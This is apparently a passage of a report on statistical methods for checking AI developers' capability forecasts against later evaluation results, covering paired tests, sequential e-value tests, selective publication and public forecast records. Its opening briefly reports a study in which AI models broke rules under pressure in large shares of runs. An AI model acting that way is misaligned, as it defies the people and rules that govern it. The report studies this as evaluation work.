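Some researchers now also resample whole scenarios instead of single runs. In their test of rule-breaking under pressure, Li and colleagues kept the two versions of each scenario together and used the same resampled scenarios for both models. Grok-4.20 misbehaved in 62.8% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8%. The models' separate 95% intervals overlapped, but the interval for the difference ran from 5.2 to 32.9 points, which excludes zero. Pairing the models removes the effect of scenario difficulty they share, and clustering the two versions avoids counting each scenario twice.

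Recent work on hierarchical models mostly deals with variation inside a test. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a hierarchical model as an alternative to the bootstrap, partly because it gives more stable estimates for tasks with few questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) nests answers within questions, and questions within combinations of a model and a task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a hierarchical model to repeated tests of one system, including tests of how much prompt wording changes the score. These methods can make each result r more precise, but they would not by themselves show how far a model's unexpected result on one suite carries over to its other suites, because each combination of model and suite supplies only one forecasting error.

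Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, partly because false positives are hardest to control at about that size without losing power. Under the same rule, an analyst couldn't test the twelve-pair example even if its pairs were independent. Many evaluations lack such safeguards. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

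### How many models a test needs

When ρ is close to 1, the power of a test depends on the number of models and hardly at all on the number of pairs. The earlier formula for sample size still works if s is the standard deviation of the model means, 4.24 points, instead of that of the pairs. For 80% power at the 5% level:

| True cushion | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 7 |
| 3 points | 13 |
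| 2 points | 28 |
| 1 point | 111 |

These figures are slightly too low for small samples. A t-test would need about nine models to detect a 4-point cushion, and with the four models in the example it would detect a cushion of that size only about 40% of the time.

A developer needs 28 models to detect a 2-point cushion, which would take more than nine years at three releases a year. Treating the pairs as independent makes the task look much easier. By that calculation, 24 pairs are enough, and a developer could collect them by testing eight models on three suites each.

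Whether to spend money on more suites or more models depends on ρ. In the example, increasing the number of suites per model from three to 30 would reduce the standard error only from 2.12 to 2.10, while testing a fifth model on three suites would reduce it to 1.90. If ρ were only 0.1, three suites per model would give as much information as 2.5 independent pairs, and ten would give as much as 5.3, so adding suites would be a cheap way to gain power.

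## Testing again as new results arrive

A record long enough to test takes years to build, and nobody will wait that long to look at the results. Testers will measure old models again with better tools, and analysts will recalculate the p-value after each release. The developer will make new forecasts before the old ones resolve, and will change its method when a forecast misses. Any of these can make the test misleading even if every calculation is correct.

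### Keeping the best of several scores

A single test run may miss part of what a model can do, so testers have good reason to measure it more than once. Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) treat the highest level of danger that any test detects as a lower bound on what a model can do. This bound holds if tests never give false positives, which Bova et al. assume to keep the mathematics manageable.

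Real scores are noisy, so the highest of several is too high on average, even when neither the model nor the testing has improved. If the noise in each run is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the highest of four scores exceeds the true score by 1.03σ on average. If σ is 3 points, the excess is about 3.1 points.

| Runs | Average excess of the highest score, in points | Chance that some run beats an exactly right forecast |
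|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 94% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 99.9% |

This bias makes forecasts look too low, which is the safer direction for an error, and it partly offsets the elicitation gap. But its size depends on how many times the testers tried, which has little to do with how much capability they missed. A critic who keeps testing until a run beats the forecast will nearly always succeed.

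Only noise that differs between runs contributes to the excess. If every run uses the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which is highest. When the scores have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90, measured over all test items, among fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models. At that correlation, the 3.1-point excess would fall to about 1 point.

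To correct for the bias, an analyst also has to know how many tries there were, and outsiders often don't. Before launching Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Developers should therefore log every run, including unpublished ones.

Forecasts of the best score any model will reach have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They estimate that luck inflated the top score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. A forecast of 78.5% for the record would count as too low, even though the leading models' true scores were probably slightly below 78.5%.

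A score can also rise on re-testing because elicitation really improved. Suppose a developer forecast 54% and the first run gave 50%. Testers then try three new scaffolds and get 53%, 58% and 51%. Using the highest score makes d +4. If the testers run the best-scoring scaffold four more times and those runs average 55%, d is +1, and the other 3 points were probably luck. The remaining rise from 50% to 55% may be a real gain, but its standard error is 3.4 points because the first score came from one run. Running the old scaffold four more times and comparing the two new averages would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points.

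Rerunning the same tasks is not enough if testers used them to improve their prompts, because the prompts may suit those tasks unusually well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend freezing a shortlist of configurations once tuning ends, then evaluating it on separate items. They repeatedly split these items in two, using one part to choose a configuration and the other to score it.

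The forecast should also name the re-test dates, such as release and six and twelve months later, and give a separate prediction for each. The highest score so far can only rise, so without fixed dates the pair never has a final result. If testers record the confirmation score at each date, whether or not it is a new high, the change between dates estimates the gain from elicitation.

### Checking the p-value after every release

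An ordinary p-value is valid only if the decision to stop collecting data doesn't depend on the results. A developer with accurate forecasts could test its record after each release and announce success the first time p fell below 0.05. A regulator looking for a reason to raise an alarm could do the same with the opposite null hypothesis.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much this matters in medical trials. The figures are for a two-sided test at a nominal 5%, with equally spaced looks at the accumulating data:

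| Looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Running a one-sided test at 5% five times as results arrive gives about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is certain. The guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives 19% for five tests, but in Pocock's table that is the figure for ten. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives 14% for four interim analyses and a final one.

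The last column shows Pocock's remedy, in which researchers decide in advance how many times they will test the data and require a smaller p-value each time than they would for a single test. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned analyses. At the last one, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test but was well above the required 0.0158. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

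This works for AI only if someone can fix the number of looks in advance. Nobody knows how many models a company will release in five years, so it is easier to commit to testing on fixed dates. The tests could follow Anthropic's Risk Reports, which appear regularly and, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, cover all publicly deployed models. Testing every six months for five years would take ten looks, each at a significance level of about 1%. Testing once a year would halve the number of looks and allow a level of 1.58%, but the regulator could learn of a problem up to six months later.

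### Betting against the null hypothesis

*Anytime-valid* tests let an analyst check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets. A bettor wagers against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. Statisticians call the winnings an *e-value*.

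To test whether forecasts are conservative, the bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each model in order of release. The differences have to be fractions, so 8 points is 0.08. Before seeing a result, the bettor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. The result then changes the bettor's money by a factor of 1 − λd, so the bettor gains when the model scores below its forecast. With a constant stake, the money after n models is

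E = ∏ (1 − λdᵢ), multiplied over i = 1 to n

The money can't fall below zero because d can't exceed 1. The null hypothesis is that, given everything known before each result, the expected value of d for that model is zero or more. If so, each factor has an expected value of 1 or less, and the bettor can't expect to gain. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use Ville's inequality, a theorem that limits the probability of the money ever reaching 1/α to at most α if the null hypothesis is true. A 5% test therefore rejects the null hypothesis if the money reaches 20 at any time.

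Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, call a hypothesis about every single step a strong null and warn that rejecting it may mean little. In their example, one forecaster is slightly better than another every seventh day and much worse on the other six. A powerful test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, even though it is worse on average. Similarly, a bettor who varied the stake could win against a developer that was cautious about only a few of its models.

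Keeping λ constant avoids this. The test is then also valid under a weaker null hypothesis, that the average expected difference up to each point in the record is zero or more. Numbers with a given average have their largest product when they are all equal, so if the expected factors average 1 or less, their product can't exceed 1. Rejecting this null means that, at some point in the record, the forecasts up to then had been conservative on average.

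For the four model means in the twelve-pair example, with λ = 1:

E = 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.17

This is far below 20. At the same rate of growth, the bettor would need 78 models to reach it, which would take 26 years at three releases a year. The opposite bet, which tests the ECB's presumption that forecasts are prudent, uses 1 + λd and ends at 0.85, so it gives no reason for alarm either.

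The test should use model means because every bet must be fair. Betting on the twelve pairs separately would raise E to 1.59, but those bets would not be fair, because pairs from the same model are correlated. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read financial charts, likewise bets on whole episodes when the scores within them are dependent.

Growth is slow because the stake is kept at 1 to allow for a model that beats its forecast by 100 points. If no result could exceed its forecast by more than 20 points, the stake λ could be as high as 5. E would then be 1.97 after four models, and the bettor would need about 18 models to reach 20. But we would have to be certain of the 20-point limit, and a safety test should allow for results that exceed it. It is safer to raise the stake based on the forecast itself. If the forecast is 60%, d can't exceed 0.4, so the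 stake can be as high as 2.5.

The bettor can also base the stake on earlier results, provided they set it before the next one. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) proves that every fair betting game on the mean of bounded values has this form, with some rule for choosing λ. Adapting the stake to the evidence can grow the money faster, but it removes the protection against the weaker null.

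Researchers have developed such tests for bank risk forecasts, and *On E-Backtesting* (2026) examines how the betting strategy and sample size affect the chance of catching banks that underestimate their risk. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that a bank can pass these tests by deliberately overstating its risk. AI evaluators are only beginning to use these methods, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that no such methods yet existed for highly targeted audits that adapt as results arrive.

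An ordinary t-test run at times planned in advance needs far fewer models than the betting test, so it is better suited to a short record. The betting test is more useful as a permanent monitor that a regulator can update after every release, because it requires no schedule and no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Forecasts that overlap

If a developer forecasts two years ahead and makes a new forecast every six months, four forecasts are awaiting results at any time. An unexpected advance in training methods would make all four too low. The differences between forecast and result would then be correlated, even if each came from a separate model, because the developer made each forecast before seeing the results of the previous ones.

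Economists usually handle this with a method that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. They designed it to compare two forecasters, but it tests whether the average of a series is zero, so an analyst can apply it to d directly. If each forecast looks h steps ahead, good forecasts can have errors that are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. The test adds those covariances to the variance:

DM = √T × mean(d) / √(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)

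Here T is the number of differences, γ₀ is their variance and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart. For small samples, a standard correction replaces √T with √(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) and uses the t-distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the four model means in the example came from such forecasts. With h = 1 there is no overlap, and the corrected test gives the same p-value as the t-test on the model means, 0.078. The p-value rises to 0.13 with h = 2 and 0.24 with h = 3, but all of the increase comes from the small-sample correction. The variance estimate, which is meant to allow for overlap, falls from 13.5 to 13 and then 12, because four values are too few to estimate the covariances. With h = 4 the formula gives zero divided by zero.

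In short series the estimated variance can be negative, which makes the statistic impossible to calculate. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports simulations of forecasts made six steps ahead, in which the estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but the statistic is then infinite, and a developer whose average difference was even slightly below zero would pass automatically. It would be safer to decide in advance that a developer with a negative variance estimate does not pass.

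Harvey and colleagues got the best results from a different variance estimate, which can't be negative and has its own critical values. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), who had recommended that method, warn that when there are few forecasts, the usual test can make one forecaster look better by chance. They also quote an earlier description of accurate testing at long horizons as an "unresolved challenge".

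Overlap affects the betting test too. A bettor can't simply multiply the factors, because some of the stakes would come before earlier bets had resolved. Arnold and colleagues split the record into h interleaved series, multiply within each and average the products. With h = 2, models A and C form one series and B and D the other:

E = (1.08 × 1.05 + 1.05 × 0.98) / 2 = 1.08

Even then, an analyst who wants to be able to stop at any time can't use the usual threshold of 20. One correction raises the threshold to about 38 for h = 2 and applies it to the average of the highest values that the series have reached. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes this kind of correction and an alternative, which reduces each e-value to allow for the worst possible outcome of the bets still open.

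A simpler solution is to score only forecasts that don't overlap. In eight years, a developer that forecasts two years ahead every six months makes 16 forecasts, but only four of them cover separate periods. If the developer also forecast six months ahead each time, the analyst would have 16 forecasts that don't overlap, although success at six months is only weak evidence of success at two years.

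### When the errors drift

All the tests so far average over the whole record, but the developer's next decision is about a model that isn't in it. In the example, the average difference is −4, but a straight line fitted to the four model means rises by 3 points per release and puts the next model 3.5 points above its forecast. The next model has about a 23% chance of beating its forecast if the four means are independent draws from one normal distribution, and about an 80% chance if the linear trend continues.

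Four points can't settle which description is right. The slope has a standard error of 0.95 points and only two degrees of freedom, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +7.1 points per release. If the order were random, the means would come out in rising order one time in 12. Before model D, the same method would have predicted a difference of −3 for it, 5 points below the actual difference. Even if the trend is linear, the 95% prediction interval for the next model runs from −11 to +18.

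The possible causes make the trend more worrying. If progress is accelerating and the developer extrapolates from older models, its forecasts will become less cautious with each release. The early overestimates keep the average below zero, but they don't protect anyone from the later underestimates. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose bias reverses halfway through the year, so a check of the full year might find no bias.

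The tests can also fall behind. In simulations by Bova and colleagues, once evaluators stopped building sensitive tests for dangers just above a threshold, the gap between detected and true danger grew quickly as models improved. With the weaker of two sets of tests, the chance of never detecting that a model had crossed the threshold rose from just under 10% to 40%. Missing tests lower the measured d, as an outdated token budget does.

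To watch for drift, an analyst can start a new bet against the developer's prudence with each release, so that cautious forecasts for earlier models don't mask later forecasts that were too low. In the example, the bet that began with model A stands at 0.85 and one that began with model D stands at 1.02. Neither is evidence of a problem, but if later models keep exceeding their forecasts, the newer bet will reach any given threshold first. Running more bets also means the analyst has to set a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare.

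Forecasters rightly change their methods after a miss. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's capability gains were above its previous trend, and called the examination of such trends "highly noisy and backward-looking". By September 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic was judging a later model, Mythos 5.1, against a new "Mythos-era trend", and the model's score was right on it. The new trend may be the better baseline, but matching a trend revised after the last surprise is weaker evidence of foresight than matching one fixed before that surprise.

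When a developer revises its forecasting method, the new method has no track record. Pooling its forecasts with the old method's can hide an improvement or a decline, but starting a new record after every miss would let the developer discard its failures. One solution is for the developer to give each method a version number, announce any change before the next result, and keep making forecasts with the old method too. The analyst can then compare both methods on the same models and also test the forecasts the developer actually used.

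If forecast errors are drifting steadily upward, a correction equal to the last miss will always be too small. Model D beat its forecast by 2 points, but if the trend continues, the next model will beat its forecast by 3.5, so raising that forecast by 2 points would leave it 1.5 points too low. Raising it by 3.5 points would cover the expected drift but leave no margin for error. If the drift was an illusion and the old average error of −4 still applies, the same increase would make the forecast 7.5 points too high on average. A trend from four models is too weak to prove that the method has failed, but it is a good enough reason to risk forecasting too high for one release.

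## What published forecasts show beside later results

Nobody appears to have published a formal test of an AI developer's capability forecasts against later results, and there is barely enough public data for one. Developers have published few numerical forecasts, and most of those can't be checked against a published result. Outsiders' forecasts are better documented, because survey organizers and forecasting researchers wrote down their questions, dates and scoring rules in advance. But a survey respondent's errors are weak evidence about the forecasts of a company that can watch its own training runs, so the two records should be assessed separately.

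### Developers' forecasts

The nearest thing to a testable forecast is a set of probabilities Anthropic published in May 2024 that its model Claude 3 Opus would pass certain warning lines after three more months of elicitation. A month later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* described the tests of its next model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Anthropic, describes using small tests to predict what a model would do when it faced far more requests. According to a Russian press account, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its model Gemini 4 Argon was above the company's own capability trend.

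| Developer | Date | What it predicted | Form | Later result | Sign of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before GPT-4 finished training | Success on coding problems | Scores | Close to the forecasts | Near zero, negative on the easiest problems |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Claude 3 Opus passing warning lines | Probabilities of 30%, 30% and 5% | No published re-test | Unknown |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | The most harmful response among up to 90,000 requests | Probabilities | Measured on other requests from the same pool | Positive in 34% of cases |
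| Google DeepMind | No dated forecast | General capability | Trend line | Argon above the trend | Positive, if a trend counts as a forecast |
| Signatories of the EU Code | Unpublished | When models will reach higher risk tiers | Dates | Unpublished | Unknown |

OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions are now mostly of historical interest because the method suited a period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. The company registered the predictions before training ended, based only on smaller models, and published them in its 2023 technical report. It sorted most of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's success on each. The main error was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

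In 2024, Anthropic's testing teams informally estimated the chances that Claude 3 Opus would pass the company's warning lines, assuming three months of better elicitation and no further pretraining. They gave it a 30% chance for autonomy, a 30% chance for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance for cyberattacks. To pass the autonomy line, the model had to succeed on half of five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

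Anthropic does not seem to have published a re-test of Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly the stronger model, solving 64% of the problems on an internal coding test against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, and it stayed below the company's safety thresholds. That does not establish that the older model would have stayed below them too, because Anthropic had designed new evaluations in the meantime. It now judged autonomy by whether the model could write code that passed preset checks, rather than by the five tasks. It also didn't run its full evaluation protocol, because the new model had not reached the fourfold rise in Effective Compute that required it.

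The 30% forecast was also ambiguous. One contributor later explained that they had based their prediction on the new warning lines Anthropic expected to write for its next round of tests, and that colleagues may have been thinking of the existing ones. The figure may therefore combine predictions of two different events.

Even a complete set of outcomes would have settled little. If the three events were independent, the Poisson-binomial method gives this chance of two or more crossings:

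(0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95) + 2 × (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.11

Two crossings would therefore have been weak evidence that the probabilities were too low, while three would have been strong evidence, with a p-value of 0.0045. If the model had crossed none of the lines, the p-value for concluding that the probabilities were not too low would have been 0.47. It is also doubtful that the crossings are independent, since a better scaffold tends to help with many tasks at once. If the model always crossed the autonomy and weapons lines together or not at all, the chance of at least two crossings would be 30% or more.

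### Forecasts of rare behavior

The 2025 forecasts answer a different question. A developer may test a model on a thousand harmful requests and then release it to people who send billions. For each request, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability p that the model's response would show the behavior in question, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

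log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one request in n reaches. By extending the line to a larger n, a developer can use a test of at most 1,000 requests to predict the worst response to expect among, say, 90,000.

The method was tested on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. Its forecast of the worst response was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed a log-normal distribution, was too low 72% of the time and tended to miss by more. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the newer method leaned toward safety. It would still make a poor upper bound, because the actual risk exceeded it in about one case in three.

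This may be the only published set of a developer's forecasts with enough pairs for a statistical test, but the test would be narrow because the researchers drew the small and large samples from the same pool of requests, so the model and the kind of user stayed the same. They acknowledge that real attackers would change their requests in response to the model, which would push d upward. Many of the pairs also concern the same substance, so they aren't fully independent. If only the 19 substances counted as independent, and the forecasts for six of them were usually too low, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.08.

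### A trend is a weak substitute for a forecast

Google DeepMind's index, which combines 92 tests, had been rising by 0.091 points a month, and after 1 April 2026 it rose by 0.118 points a month. At those rates, a forecast that extended the earlier trend from April would have been about 0.16 points too low by October. The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant, though Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed this to greater investment and computing power, and its report found no significant acceleration from AI doing the research.

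That explanation doesn't excuse a low forecast, because a company knows its own investment plans, and a forecast made inside Google could have included the extra computing power. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The cause of the leap matters a great deal for the next forecast, but it doesn't change the sign of d.

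DeepMind does not appear to have recorded in advance how capable it expected Argon to be, which is the main weakness of this case. Its staff may have privately forecast a result above the trend, so the model may not have surprised them. The same goes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which also came out above its developer's earlier trend. These results suggest that simple extrapolation has recently been too low at both companies, but they aren't evidence about the forecasts the companies used to plan their safeguards.

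The EU's Code of Practice should eventually produce better evidence, but none of the timelines its signatories must give the AI Office appears to be public.

### Outsiders' forecasts

The most useful outside record is the AI 2025 survey, in which 421 people predicted test scores and other signs of progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results. The same results can be used to score forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, who extrapolated to January 2026, and by a handful of people who answered the survey's questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons doubled every seven months. For METR, the table extends this trend by one year.

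RE-Bench tests machine-learning research on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert's result. OSWorld contains everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

| Forecaster | Date | Test | Form | Forecast | Result | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Score, strong elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 |
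| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Cybench | Score, strong elicitation | 66% | 82% | +16 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | RE-Bench | Score, little elicitation | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40, but not a fair pair |
| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified | Median score | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench | Median score | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | OSWorld | Median score | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
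| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath | Median score | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| AI 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench | Median score | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Group score forecast | 77.3% | 80.9% | +3.6 |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | Cybench | Group score forecast | 62.3% | 82% | +19.7 |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | OSWorld | Group score forecast | 52.3% | 72.6% | +20.3 |
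| METR | March 2025 | Time horizon, early 2026 | Trend line | About 2.7 hours | 12 hours | Positive, about two doublings |

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts of 87% and 66% can reasonably be compared with the published results, because the forecasts drew on the best scores from public leaderboards. When the researchers tried their method on older data from other tests, its typical error was 9.5 points, so a 16-point miss on hacking is large but not extraordinary. They had also noticed that few people had yet put much effort into getting high Cybench scores out of models. A trend fitted to such scores will be too low once people try harder, even if the models improve as expected.

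The lower forecasts, 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench, assumed a simple scaffold that stopped a model after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Nobody seems to have run that scaffold on the best models of January 2026. Comparing these forecasts with the best public scores would make d about +27 on both tests, but much of that difference could come from the better scaffolds used to get those scores. The RE-Bench forecast has the same problem.

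They also expected the best RE-Bench score to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model had passed that level by the end of 2025. The forecast was about a year too late, though the event fell inside the interval, which was almost eight years wide. The mismatch in elicitation affects this comparison too.

### What the survey can support

Four of the five median forecasts for 2025 were below the results. Epoch AI considers the forecasts mostly accurate, which is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The pattern is less reassuring for safety, because the largest error was on hacking, the most clearly dangerous of the five skills. The respondents were not skeptical about AI progress, since half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

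Some differences depend on scoring details. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher if tested. An earlier RE-Bench score, in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, also covered only five tasks, and the organizers had estimated it by eye from a graph. These measurements are too rough to tell whether a difference of 0.03 is really positive or negative. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its comparison, which doubled d from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

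Respondents may have overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified partly because some reasoned from about the 71.7% score that OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the organizers did not count this score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and their rules allowed only one. Under those rules, the record in December 2024 was 62%. A respondent who expected a 16-point gain over o3 was in effect forecasting under more generous rules than those used to determine the result.

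A t-test on the four percentage scores gives a mean difference of +6.6 points and a p-value of 0.18 under the null hypothesis that the forecasts are prudent. A sign test on all five forecasts gives a p-value of 0.19. Neither result is statistically significant, and both tests overstate how much information the data contain. The same group made all five forecasts at about the same time, and the outcomes all come from the same year of progress, so the five pairs are closer to one observation than to five.

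The other forecasters add little evidence. Their forecasts for Cybench were 16, 20 and 19.7 points too low, but all three errors come from the same surprising result. Only three or four people had answered on Metaculus, and their forecast for SWE-bench Verified erred in the opposite direction from the other two.

More years of forecasts would help test for a consistent lean. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to a second round, which closed on 25 January 2026. If each year counts as one observation, a sign test could reach the 5% level after five years at the earliest, and only if all five yearly averages fell on the same side.

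### Biology and risk levels

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If these estimates were right and the events were independent, the chance of all three rising was about 12% (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3), so the result is only weak evidence that the estimates were too low.

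Respondents gave 40% to a fourth question, about persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the question never had an answer. If it counts as a rise, the p-value for four rises out of four is 0.047, and if it doesn't, the p-value for three or more out of four is 0.28. Whether the forecasts fail at the 5% level therefore depends on how this question is scored, so this record can't support a verdict either way.

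Respondents gave the event less than even odds on only one of the three resolved questions, the one about weapons. They doubted that models could give untrained people meaningful help, and Epoch AI points to another 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated such help. That two groups made the same mistake about the most dangerous subject deserves attention, but it is far too little evidence for a test.

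But a model can receive a higher risk level without having crossed the threshold. Anthropic applies its stricter standard when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Google's safety report on Argon uses similar wording for cyberattacks and biological information, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi).

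A capability threshold can be recorded as crossed, not crossed or not ruled out. If the forecast was about the developer's decision, "not ruled out" counts as the event happening, because the developer changed its safeguards. If it was about the model's ability, the result is still unknown. A forecaster who wrote "30% chance of reaching the threshold" without saying which they meant could claim to be right under either reading.

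### Longer-range forecasts

METR's main forecast in 2025 was that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. That forecast isn't due until 2030, but extending the underlying trend by one year gives 50 × 2^(12/7) = 164 minutes, or about 2.7 hours. METR later estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the lower end of that estimate's interval, 5 hours, is almost twice the extrapolated figure, so d is positive, although its size is very uncertain.

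The forecast and the later result are only a rough pair. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and a doubling time of four months would have given 6.7 hours, which is inside the interval. METR's shortage of hard tasks would also tend to make a positive d look smaller than it is.

The scenario *AI 2027* came with its own forecasts of METR's measurements, using the length of task that AI models complete 80% of the time. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model's central forecast. But the graph the forecasters originally shared contained an error and showed a steeper path, and progress ran at only 0.66 times that pace. The forecast was therefore very slightly too low according to the model, but much too high according to the graph. A test should use whichever version the forecasters named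 as final before the results came in, and here they hadn't named one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. For four measures of AI progress, the outcomes that occurred had been given an average probability of 24.6% by domain experts and 9.7% by superforecasters. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

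These seem to be the chances the groups gave to progress at least that fast. If so, they should have averaged about 50%, because a result is equally likely to fall at any percentile of a well-calibrated forecast. The chance that four independent, well-calibrated forecasts would give probabilities adding up to s or less is s⁴/24, when s is at most 1. That chance is 0.04 for the experts' total and 0.001 for the superforecasters'.

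The Olympiad question needs care because it asked for a year and can be scored now only because AI won gold early. Without it, the p-values are 0.12 and 0.008. The remaining three measures are hardly independent, since the same models tend to set records on all of them. If the three were counted as a single forecast, the p-values would be roughly 0.30 and 0.12. The superforecasters' record is the strongest evidence of low forecasts in any of these cases, but its strength depends on how closely the measures are related.

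### The bias from missing pairs

Every calculation so far uses the pairs that happen to be public. If low forecasts are less likely to end up in the record than high ones, the record will look too cautious. Let q be the true share of results that beat their forecasts, s₊ the share of those that become public, and s₋ the share of the others that do. The share an outsider sees is

q × s₊ / (q × s₊ + (1 − q) × s₋)

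Suppose half of all results beat their forecasts, but only half of those become public, compared with 90% of the rest. An outsider would see that 36% of public results (0.25/0.70) beat their forecasts and conclude that the forecasts err on the safe side. More public pairs of forecasts and results would make the outsider more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

A developer can pass the test because one model's results are missing. In the twelve-pair example, the t-test on the means of models A to D gave a p-value of 0.078. Model D was the only one that beat its forecasts. If the developer had never published model D's results, the other three means would average −6, with a standard error of 1 and a p-value of 0.013, and the developer would pass.

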